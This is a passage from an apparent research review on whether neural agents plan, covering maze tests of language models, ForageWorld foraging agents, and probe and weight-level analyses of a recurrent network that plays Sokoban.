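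The interventions don't show whether the model uses the decoded map. The successful ones copied every layer, which at the grid's tokens amounts to giving the model the other grid and at the last token amounts to copying the answer for that grid. The failed ones don't rule out that the model uses the map, because later layers can still attend to the unaltered grid. Nobody has edited the decoded map or plans here, as researchers have done with maze transformers and Sokoban agents, so the probe results remain correlations. Arghal and colleagues also call causal links an open challenge.

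### Why show the whole grid?

Arghal and colleagues give three reasons for full observation. The model sees the true state, so it needs no beliefs about hidden squares, and standard algorithms can compute the optimal policy. Full observation also rules out other causes of mistakes, such as poor memory or a detour to explore. Finally, models did badly when the researchers covered the grid in fog that lifted only within three squares of the agent. GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps and headed into known dead ends, and GPT-OSS-20B also walked into walls. With so many errors, the researchers couldn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of commitment to the goal.

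The optimal policy is much harder to compute when part of the grid is hidden. Suppose an agent stands between two corridors, each five squares long, with the goal at the end of one. It needs 5 moves if it can see the goal. Otherwise it must guess, and half the time it walks 5 squares in, 5 back and 5 to the goal, so even a perfect agent averages 10 moves. Comparing the agent with A* on the full map would count the first five moves after a wrong guess as errors. It should instead be compared with the best policy given what it has seen so far, and computing that policy means considering every map that fits those observations. If 25 squares are unknown and each could be open or a wall, there are about 34 million such maps.

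The third reason depends on the model and may not last. In tests by Sandfuchs and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B saw only a 5×5 window but reached the goal in every run on all three 19×21 grids. On one grid, their routes averaged 44 to 52 steps, compared with 25 for the shortest route on the full map. Some of the extra steps were unavoidable because the models didn't know the way.

Models had more trouble when the environment also hid where they were. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) uses text mazes in which rivers carry the agent in an unknown direction and pits teleport it. In a few runs on 5×4 mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40 per cent. Letting them write notes before each move raised these rates to 60 and 70 per cent, so keeping track of the maze was a large part of the difficulty.

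Researchers can also hide the rules and leave the map visible. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of mazes with keys, switches and decoys, without explaining what any of them did. The researchers know the rules, so they can still use breadth-first search over the agent's position, direction, inventory and the state of every mechanism to find d, the fewest actions needed to reach the goal. They scored each run as 1 − d(end)/d(start), so an agent earns credit for picking up the right key even if it never reaches the goal.

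Three models solved only 6 of 150 runs, and none of the 105 that contained a switch and a gate. In 38 of those, the model stood on a working switch but never got through the maze, so reaching the switch wasn't the only obstacle. Poor vision may have been another obstacle, since removing a text description of the scene in earlier trials cut solved runs from 27 to 5 out of 45.

### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, chose a world where the agent sees much less. They built ForageWorld from Craftax, the fast survival game mentioned earlier. The map is 96×96 squares, and the agent sees 9×11 of them at a time. The agent must find cows to eat, water to drink and safe places to sleep while avoiding predators. Cows live in scattered patches that run out as the agent eats and refill slowly. Each episode has a new map.

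At each step, the reward is 0.1 × (1 + the number of levels above half − the number below half), where the levels are health, food, drink and energy. An agent earns 0.5 when all four are above half, and 0.1 when two are above and two below. Because the reward depends on the agent's condition rather than its location, there is no single target to move at test time.

The agents are model-free, with a recurrent layer of 512 units that serves as memory. Each trained for 3 billion steps, which took 24 to 48 hours on one GPU. Simmons-Edler and colleagues added one unusual training objective, which required the network to predict the agent's position relative to where it started.

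They then studied the agents with methods from animal research. In a new map, an agent first made widening loops around its starting point, much as ants and bees do, and later travelled more directly between patches it had already found. The reward did not specifically encourage exploration. Agents without the recurrent layer survived for much less time, and one example agent got trapped in small loops.

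The researchers fitted a regression to 7,978 decisions to find out how agents chose among known patches. Each decision was taken from 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently (weight about 0.6) and patches where they had seen more cows (about 0.5). No other factor had a weight above 0.1. The regression shows that the choices weren't random, but it leaves out the distance to each patch. A recently visited patch is often close, so an agent that went to whatever food was nearby could show the same preference.

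The main evidence for planning comes from linear probes that predict the agent's position a chosen number of steps in the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained them on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline derived from the agents' average movement. In a later account under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning.

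The probes' success at predicting future positions is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because the extra objective trains the network to represent its current position. That position is a good clue to where the agent will be 50 steps later, especially as agents spend about a quarter of their time asleep. Without this objective, the probes fell to chance for both past and future positions, but the agents' movement patterns hardly changed, although they earned less reward on large maps. If the probes had detected the plans behind that movement, the movement should have changed too, unless the network held the same plans in a form that the probes couldn't read.

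A fairer baseline would predict the future position from the agent's true current position and its last few moves. Even a probe that beat this baseline would have recovered only a future location, not the sequence of actions leading there. The study also includes no interventions on the decoded positions. According to the 2026 account, behaviour alone is hardly enough to distinguish an agent that plans its route from one that follows a simple rule or decides from moment to moment.

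### Foraging without an answer key

Researchers have to rely heavily on methods from animal research in ForageWorld because nobody can compute the best plan. Cows and predators move, most of the map is hidden, and an episode can last up to 100,000 steps. When an agent walks to an empty patch, researchers can't tell whether it has made a mistake, is exploring sensibly or is avoiding a predator. They also can't calculate how far ahead it needed to look. But they can study memory and exploration, which a fully visible grid doesn't require.

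A simpler foraging task can recover part of the answer. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a partly hidden world with two patches, where the reward per step falls by about 1 per cent for each step the agent stays. The marginal value theorem, a result from ecology, gives the best time to leave. The agent should stay for the number of steps n that maximises

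(total reward from the patch) / (travel time + n).

The best stay in a patch is 86 steps if the next patch is 50 steps away, and 115 steps if it is 100 steps away. Researchers can therefore label each departure as early or late, even though the agent sees only part of the world.

Fonseca and colleagues report that agents with a learned model of the environment came closer to these optimal times than model-free agents. All the agents trained for only 1.5 million steps, 1/2,000 of the number used in ForageWorld, which may have put the model-free agents at a disadvantage. The theorem covers only the time to leave, so researchers can use it to check an agent's timing but not a route decoded from its network.

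## Sokoban levels, the repeated recurrent network and thinking time

An agent needs a plan in Sokoban because one careless push can make a level unsolvable, while in most small mazes it hardly needs one. The agent sees the whole board, and nothing moves until it does. A solver can also find a shortest solution, whereas nobody can compute the best plan in ForageWorld. Much of the evidence about plans in model-free agents comes from Sokoban, and most of that evidence comes from a single type of recurrent network.

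### Pushes that can't be undone

The agent moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and must get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the box, nothing moves. The agent can't pull boxes.

To push a box away from a wall, the agent would have to stand where the wall is. A box against the outer wall can therefore only slide along it, and a box in a corner can't move at all. If there is no free target along that wall, the agent can no longer finish the level. Order matters too, because a box in a good position can block the only route for another.

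Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave their agents 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for each step. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used the same rewards, except that each step gave −0.1. Later papers from FAR.AI, their research organisation, analysed the internals of the network they trained.

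With the larger penalty, an agent that finishes in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. An agent that places three boxes and traps the fourth loses points on every step until the episode ends after 91 to 120 steps, which leaves it with a score between −6.1 and −9. Both agents may collect the same rewards for their first three boxes, so an agent that looks only at the next reward can't tell the two courses apart.

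### Levels sorted by which agents failed

Guez and colleagues also published the levels in a collection called Boxoban. Each board is 10×10 squares, including the border wall, and has four boxes and four targets.

| Set | Number of levels | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for testing | Taken directly from the generator, without repeats |
| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for testing | A small recurrent network failed ten times |
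| Hard | 3,332 | A larger recurrent network failed ten times |

The network used to select the medium set solved about 95 per cent of the unfiltered levels, even though the researchers erased its memory at every step. The network used to select the hard set had trained on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85 per cent.

The labels therefore record which levels two particular agents failed to solve and don't measure planning depth. The agents may have failed a level because it needs a long look-ahead or because its layout was unusual. The medium set may also favour agents that think across several moves, since the network used to select it had to start afresh at each move. Experiments on thinking time mostly use this set, so their results may not hold for levels of equal depth chosen in another way.

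A solver gives a measure that doesn't depend on any trained agent. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues solved the levels with A* and published the solutions. The median solution for the unfiltered training levels takes 30 steps. As on the 5×5 grid, solution length doesn't measure planning depth. To measure that, a researcher would also have to work out how far ahead an agent must look to reject each wrong push.

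Boxoban has no setting for depth, but researchers can build levels whose depth they control. The FAR.AI group made a template in which the agent must move boxes from left to right through vertical lanes, and each extra lane lengthens the route. Their network solved these levels on boards of up to 15×15 squares, with five lanes, and failed on all larger ones. Running it on boards larger than 10×10 required replacing its output layer, which accepts only the training size.

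### A memory laid out like the board

Earlier researchers had built networks whose structure copied a planning algorithm. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan without that built-in structure. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC(D,N), has D layers and runs them N times per move.

An LSTM is a recurrent layer with a memory that it can keep, overwrite or read out. A ConvLSTM has such a memory at every square of a grid and updates it with 3×3 convolutions. At each step t, the network does the following:

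1. A few convolutional layers turn the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, iₜ, with 32 channels per square.
2. The first ConvLSTM layer updates its memory using iₜ, its own previous output and the previous output of the last layer.
3. Each later layer does the same, but uses the new output of the layer below it. When all D layers have run, one internal tick is complete.
4. The network repeats the tick until it has run N of them, with the same weights and the same iₜ.
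5. A final block turns the last layer's output into a probability for each move and a prediction of future reward.

Write c for a layer's memory and h for its output. At tick n, layer d computes

(c_dⁿ, h_dⁿ) = ConvLSTM_d(iₜ, c_dⁿ⁻¹, h_dⁿ⁻¹, h_{d−1}ⁿ).

Inside the layer, the update is

c_dⁿ = k ⊙ c_dⁿ⁻¹ + w ⊙ g and h_dⁿ = r ⊙ tanh(c_dⁿ),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The layer computes k, w, r and g from iₜ and the two outputs. The gates k, w and r lie between 0 and 1 and set how much to keep, write and read out, while g is the new content, between −1 and 1. Suppose one entry of the memory is 0.8, with k = 0.5, w = 0.9, g = 1 and r = 0.5. The new memory is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and the output is 0.5 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.43. The FAR.AI version lets r be negative as well.

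If s stands for all the layers' memories and outputs, and F for one tick, a full step of DRC(3,3) is

sₜ = F(F(F(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

The next step starts from sₜ, so the network can continue a computation it didn't finish before the last move. This matters because, as with the maze solvers, nine layers are too few to follow every winding route. As a shortcut, the network also computes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds them to every square at the next tick. Without this shortcut, Guez and colleagues' network learned more slowly but reached the same final score.

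The layout also helps the researcher. If the network stores information about a square, the same position in its memory is the natural place to look for it, and the probes in the next section read from that position.

### Where the architecture made a difference

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from little data and benefit from extra thinking time. They compared DRC(3,3) with feedforward networks and with several designs built for planning.

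| Network | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3), without a board-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, built like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

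Recurrence alone wasn't enough, since the LSTM with a flat memory did far worse than both feedforward networks. The comparison with I2A is less clear because its reported score of 90 per cent came from somewhat different training conditions.

A value iteration network copies a standard algorithm that computes how good each square is by repeatedly updating its value from its neighbours' values. It did much better in a plain 32×32 gridworld than in Sokoban. In the gridworld, the agent walks round randomly placed blocks to a goal. After 10 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of these levels, the value iteration network 97 per cent and a convolutional network 90 per cent, so a test in the gridworld alone would have made the first two look nearly equal. One value per square suits an agent walking alone, but in Sokoban the value of standing on a square also depends on where all the boxes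 are.

DRC(3,3) also generalised well. When it trained on 10,000 Sokoban levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). On boards with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5 points, compared with 18.5 for DRC(1,1).

A network can apply nine layers of computation per move by stacking nine different layers, as DRC(9,1) does, repeating one layer nine times, or combining the two, as DRC(3,3) does with three layers repeated three times. Guez and colleagues found that repeating a single layer worked less well. DRC(9,1) learned slowly at first but ended up performing about as well as DRC(3,3). When trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) solved 94 per cent after a billion steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 91.5 per cent. DRC(9,1) also solved 80 per cent of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. An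 explicit tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94 per cent of the hard levels but took ten hours.

In the FAR.AI replication, a DRC(3,3) trained for 2 billion steps on unfiltered levels solved 42.8 per cent of the hard levels, and a ResNet trained for as long solved 26.2 per cent. But when Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared saved versions of the two that did equally well on unfiltered levels, the networks also did about equally well on harder ones. The DRC's higher score on hard levels is therefore weak evidence that it plans in a way the ResNet doesn't, since it was better at Sokoban overall and had no special advantage on difficult levels.

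### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues found more direct evidence by adding up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, during which the trained networks did nothing. The extra steps helped the networks solve about 5 per cent more of the medium levels, but the LSTM with a flat memory didn't improve.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave their network between 0 and 16 thinking steps. On the 50,000 medium levels, the success rate rose from 76.6 per cent with no thinking steps to 81.3 per cent with six, a gain of 4.7 points. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a plateau or slight decline beyond six steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 4.7-point gain to ten steps, possibly because Guez and colleagues had used up to ten, but the original measurements show it at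 six.

Six thinking steps are 18 extra ticks, or 54 more layers of computation. They changed the results as follows:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, higher return with thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, lower return with thinking | 5.26% |
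| Unsolved both ways | 16.50% |

With thinking time, the network solved about 29 per cent of the levels it had previously failed, but failed about 3 per cent of those it had previously solved. In one level, the network without thinking time first pushed a box one square to the right, after which another box could no longer reach its target. With thinking time, it started with a different box and solved the level. The right amount of thinking time varies between levels. On one level from outside Boxoban, the network succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, while on another it needed 128 to succeed.

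Levels that took more thinking steps had longer solutions on average, as would be expected if the network uses the time to look further ahead. The number of positions A* examined was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps, perhaps because the levels that are hard for A* differ from those that are hard for the network. The smaller DRC(1,1) also improved with more thinking time, but the levels it solved with more thinking didn't have longer solutions.

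Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that thinking makes the network more patient. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, the extra thinking made the first three boxes reach their targets later and the fourth sooner. Averaged over all levels, every box arrived sooner. The delays fit an agent that gives up quick rewards to avoid trapping a box, but the averages leave out boxes that never reached a target. In a failed run, the boxes that arrived may have been the easy ones, which would make the times without thinking look short.

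This effect doesn't require multiple internal ticks per move. Bush and colleagues trained two variants for 100 million steps and gave each five thinking steps on medium levels. DRC(9,1), which runs only one tick per move, solved 5.3 per cent more of them, while DRC(1,9) solved 0.8 per cent more. This shows that an ordinary recurrent network can use extra time if its memory carries over from step to step, but one agent of each kind is too few to show that stacking layers is better for thinking.

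### Walking in circles

In another level, the FAR.AI network walked down, up and down again before it touched a box, and then solved the puzzle. Given six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box and played the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the initial walking in circles "pacing" and suggest that the network does it to gain time to think.

They found 13,702 separate cycles in the 50,000 medium levels, where a cycle is a stretch of play that returns the whole board to an earlier state. Most began within the first five steps, and six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of these early cycles. They then replaced each cycle of N steps with N thinking steps. In 82 per cent of cases, no new cycle began in the next N steps. In at least 60 per cent, the board then went through exactly the same states for at least 30 steps as it had after the cycle,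 so the moves in those cycles had only given the network more time to compute.

The network's plan also improved during cycles. The accuracy score of a probe that predicts future box pushes rose by 1.40 percentage points per step within cycles, compared with 0.84 points at similar times in levels without cycles.

These results show that the network benefits from the time it spends pacing, but not that it paces because of that benefit. It might pace because its preferred move keeps changing until it settles on a plan, and thinking steps would remove that kind of pacing too.

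Reward discounting gives some reason to think that training favours selective pacing. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues discounted reward by 0.97 per step, so the 10-point bonus is worth about 4.0 points at the start of a level that takes 30 steps, and 3.3 if the agent first spends six steps pacing. Leaving aside the other rewards, pacing for six steps increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than a fifth, for example from 75 to over 90 per cent. The average gain on medium levels is far smaller, so an agent that paced on every level would earn less reward, but one that paced only where it was likely to fail could earn more.

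The training record is consistent with this. The benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that medium levels became easier for the network and that it also learned when to pace, so the thinking steps added by the researchers helped less.

Retraining the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still is a stronger test. If the agent paces to gain thinking time, it should stand still instead, mostly on levels where extra thinking steps help. If it stood still equally often on levels it could already solve, the smaller penalty would be enough to explain the change.

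### What the networks cost to train

These networks are small enough for researchers to examine closely. The FAR.AI version of DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million weights, and its ResNet has 3.07 million. Guez and colleagues published much larger counts, but later told the FAR.AI group that the networks were similar in size and that some of the published figures were typos.

Training is the larger expense. The times below assume the same illustrative 10,000 steps a second as before.

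| Agent | Training steps | New unfiltered levels solved | Time at 10,000 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, DRC(1,9) | 100 million | 84.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Bush and colleagues, DRC(9,1) | 100 million | 94.2% | 2.8 hours |
| Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, DRC(3,3), partly trained | 100 million | 95.4% | 2.8 hours |
| Bush and colleagues, DRC(3,3) | 250 million | 97.3% | 6.9 hours |
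| Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, DRC(3,3), fully trained | 2.003 billion | 99.3% | 56 hours |

The last 95 per cent of the FAR.AI training run raised the success rate by only four points on unfiltered levels, but from 47.9 to 76.6 per cent on medium levels. A researcher who needs a strong player therefore needs the full run, while one studying how the effect of thinking time arises could stop at 100 million steps and train 20 seeds with the same compute.

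Training with several seeds would be useful, because these networks don't train very reliably. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' five runs per architecture differed widely, and their scores fluctuated during training. Their results for DRC(1,1) also didn't match the original ones. The training algorithm matters too. All three groups used IMPALA, in which many copies of the game supply experience to one learner. Guez and colleagues ran 200 copies and used four GPUs for each learner. When the FAR.AI group tried PPO, the algorithm behind the Procgen agents, the network solved far fewer levels.

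## Sokoban: reading the plan from activations and weights

Solving more levels with extra thinking time suggests a network uses the time well, but it doesn't show what the network computes. Two groups looked inside DRC(3,3), the recurrent network that runs its three layers three times per move. They decoded its plans with probes, changed those plans and watched what the agent did. One group then traced the plans to individual weights.

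### One label per square

In Sokoban, whether a box can move depends only on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues therefore expected the network to store a small piece of the plan at each square. They gave every square two labels. The approach label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the push label is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. A label is "never" if its event won't happen again in that episode.

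Suppose the agent is going to push a box at (2,3) two squares right and then one down. The push label is "right" at (2,3) and (3,3), "down" at (4,3), and "never" at (4,2), where the box stays. Researchers can fill in these labels only after the episode ends, because the labels record what the agent did.

The probe for a square takes the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds there as input. With five possible labels, it has only 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They scored each probe by averaging its F1 scores for the five labels, because most squares are labeled "never" and a probe that always predicted "never" could otherwise score well.

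Probes on all three layers did far better than matching probes on the picture of the board. Letting the probe read a 3×3 patch of memory hardly helped, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the corresponding square. A probe that sees one or nine squares of the board can't work out a route across it, however obvious the route is. The comparison with the picture therefore shows only that the memory at a square contains information from further away, which would be true of almost any network with nine layers of computation per move.

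The labels, when drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes for the boxes contain fewer mistakes than the route for the agent, and most mistakes disappear within a few steps. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first plans where the boxes will go and then adds the agent's movements.

### Fifteen extra ticks

To see whether the plan improves with time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra ticks, and they decoded the plan after each one. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in every layer.

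This score measures how well the plan predicts the agent's later behaviour, though they treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. An agent that settled on a bad plan and followed it would score just as well. Comparing the decoded routes with a solver's solutions would show whether the plans are good.

A set of handcrafted levels gives better evidence that the network uses the time to look further ahead. In these levels, the agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and target lie at the far end. Making that push first blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The set has 80 levels for each corridor length.

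| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The network needs one more thinking step for every four squares added to the corridor, whereas a fixed rule such as "never block a corridor" would work equally well at every length. In the decoded plans, the agent's route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the first move changes when the route reaches the entrance. Researchers can also vary the corridor's length to control planning depth, which the standard Boxoban levels don't allow.

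In other handcrafted levels, plans change for different reasons. In one, the first decoded plan sends a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box and target. Within a few ticks, the plan switches to a longer route. In others, the plan first routes two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network performs a parallel form of bidirectional search, in which a route from the start and a route from the end meet. They show five examples of each pattern and describe this evidence as qualitative.

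### Forcing the long way round

Bush and colleagues next edited the agent's plans. They built 25 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option in both types. They rotated and reflected the levels to get 200 of each type.

The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at each square of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

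| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. Each of those figures averages five sets of vectors, and results varied widely between sets. For the agent's path in layer 3, the mean success rate was 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one.

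A row of "never" vectors might affect the network much as a row of walls would. If so, the agent would take the long way because its map had changed, as in the maze transformers whose maps researchers edited. The direction vector doesn't raise this problem, but these success rates combine the two edits.

### The same probes on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their 2024 study by changing a direction at a single square, usually the box's current square. They also used standard hard levels instead of handcrafted ones. Their probe read 192 numbers per square, from all three layers, with F1 scores of 86.4 per cent for box directions and 72.3 per cent for agent directions. It correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

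Their edit raised the probe's reading for a chosen direction and set its readings for the other labels to zero. When they chose a new direction for a box, the agent followed it in 49.3 per cent of cases. In many of the failures, the new direction would have trapped the box against a wall. They therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them without trapping the box. The success rate in this best case was 82.5 per cent.

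The best case counts a success if any of three attempts works, so chance alone would put it above the average. If each attempt had an independent 49.3 per cent chance, at least one of the three would work 87 per cent of the time. For agent directions, the average was 7.1 per cent and the best case 20.7 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that three independent attempts would give. The higher best-case figures therefore don't show that trapped boxes explain most of the failures.

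| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handcrafted, with two ways to finish | Standard hard levels |
| Edit | Several squares, repeated over many steps | One square at one step |
| Success | The agent finishes the level the long way | The next action follows the edit |
| Agent directions | 90.1–98.8% | 7.1% on average, 20.7% in the best case |
| Box directions | 56.2–80.6% | 49.3% on average, 82.5% in the best case |

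The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so 80.6 and 82.5 per cent don't confirm each other. The studies also reached different conclusions about which edits work better, probably because their levels differed. In Bush and colleagues' test of agent paths, the agent has to walk to the boxes before pushing anything. On hard levels, many of its moves are pushes, and the plan for the boxes then determines where it goes.

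Both studies show that the decoded plan influences behaviour. But when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a poor route, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The network keeps recomputing its plan from the board, so researchers have to maintain an edit for as long as they want the agent to follow it.

### Channels that hold a direction

A probe combines many activations into one arrow. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the arrows directly, because many of the layers' output channels each represent a single direction. If a box-right channel is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will go right. The team inspected and labelled all 96 channels.

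| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
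| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some are short-term, predicting moves within about 10 steps, and others are long-term, predicting moves about 10 to 50 steps away.

The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when two boxes will cross the same square. Suppose one box will move right across the square and another will later move down across it. Bush and colleagues' push label records only the next push, so it would be "right" and omit the second crossing. The network holds "down" in a long-term channel, while the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive. After the first push, the "right" activation disappears and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

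### How the weights build a route

Because the channels have clear meanings, the weights between them do too. Let R(x, y) and D(x, y) be the activations of box-right and box-down at column x and row y, with row 1 at the bottom. In simplified form, the input to box-right at one square is

a·R(x − 1, y) + b·R(x + 1, y) + c·D(x, y + 1) + e·D(x + 1, y) − k·D(x, y) + s(x, y).

The actual network spreads this calculation over several channels and gates, but the terms correspond to the parts that Taufeeque and colleagues identified:

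- The term s comes mainly from the picture. It starts routes beside boxes and targets, and it is negative where a route has to stop, such as at a wall.
- The terms with a and b extend a straight route by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
- The terms with c and e add a corner. For example, a box that arrives from above may then turn right. These weights are smaller, so routes go straight on where they can.
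- The term with k makes directions compete at the same square. The strongest one suppresses the others, a mechanism called winner-takes-all. It operates among the short-term channels.

The same weights also remove bad routes. A negative activation at a wall spreads back along the route, just as a positive one spreads forward, and cancels the last few squares. In a 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target went up, turned and ran into a wall. The negative activation spread back to an earlier junction and weakened the "down" direction there. Another route then grew from that junction and reached the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

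They repeated this edit across 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the collapse in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term channels, where negative activations also come from competition between directions.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

In one of the paper's examples, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The routes are equally long. Counting ticks from the start of the level, the network chooses between them as follows:

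1. By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible around the box and the target. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally active.
2. From the second tick to the eighth, the straight and corner weights extend these pieces. Negative inputs stop them at the target and at obstacles.
3. At the sixth tick, "down" wins on the box's square. Its channel reinforces itself a little more strongly than the "right" channel does, and the competition turns this small lead into a clear choice.
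4. The losing route fades, leaving only down and then right.

When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The preference for "down" comes from a slight imbalance in the trained weights, not from the level, since the routes are equally good.

### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what a group of channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

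They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and counted a success if it took any of the alternatives they tried.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
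| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are weak evidence about planning, because those channels sit just before the output and changing them amounts to overwriting the answer. The paper argues that the probes found a predictive representation instead of a causal one. The channels do work much better than the probe for agent directions, but for box directions the difference is under four percentage points and the error ranges overlap. The probe figures also come from hard levels, while the path-channel study used medium levels by default.

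A more demanding test of the account is to use it to predict how to repair the network. On boards much larger than the 10×10 ones in training, the original network's routes fade after about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the layers' activations by 1.2. The network could then solve a 40×40 level that it had previously failed, and zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares, up from 15×15. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop on the 40×40 level at 1.4.

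The simplified formula shows why the factor matters. If a is 0.8, for example, a signal that passes through 15 squares shrinks to 0.8¹⁵, or about 4 per cent of its original strength. Multiplying a by 1.2 gives 0.96, and about 54 per cent of the signal remains. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, and the signal grows more than fivefold, which would overwhelm the negative activations that remove bad routes.

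The successful repair changed all the weights that produce new content in the layers' memory. The repair fits the account well, except that scaling only the path channels' weights worked less well, although those are the weights that should be responsible if the account is right.

### More seeds and a feedforward network

All of these edits used one trained network. To check whether its structure was an accident, Taufeeque and colleagues automatically labelled the channels of four more networks according to how well each channel predicted future moves. Each of the five networks had between 28 and 38 box and agent channels. All of them had weights that extend routes forwards and backwards, and most had the clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels are imperfect, matching the manual box and agent labels on the original network with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent. The same structure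 therefore recurs across networks, but the evidence that it controls behaviour comes mainly from the first one.

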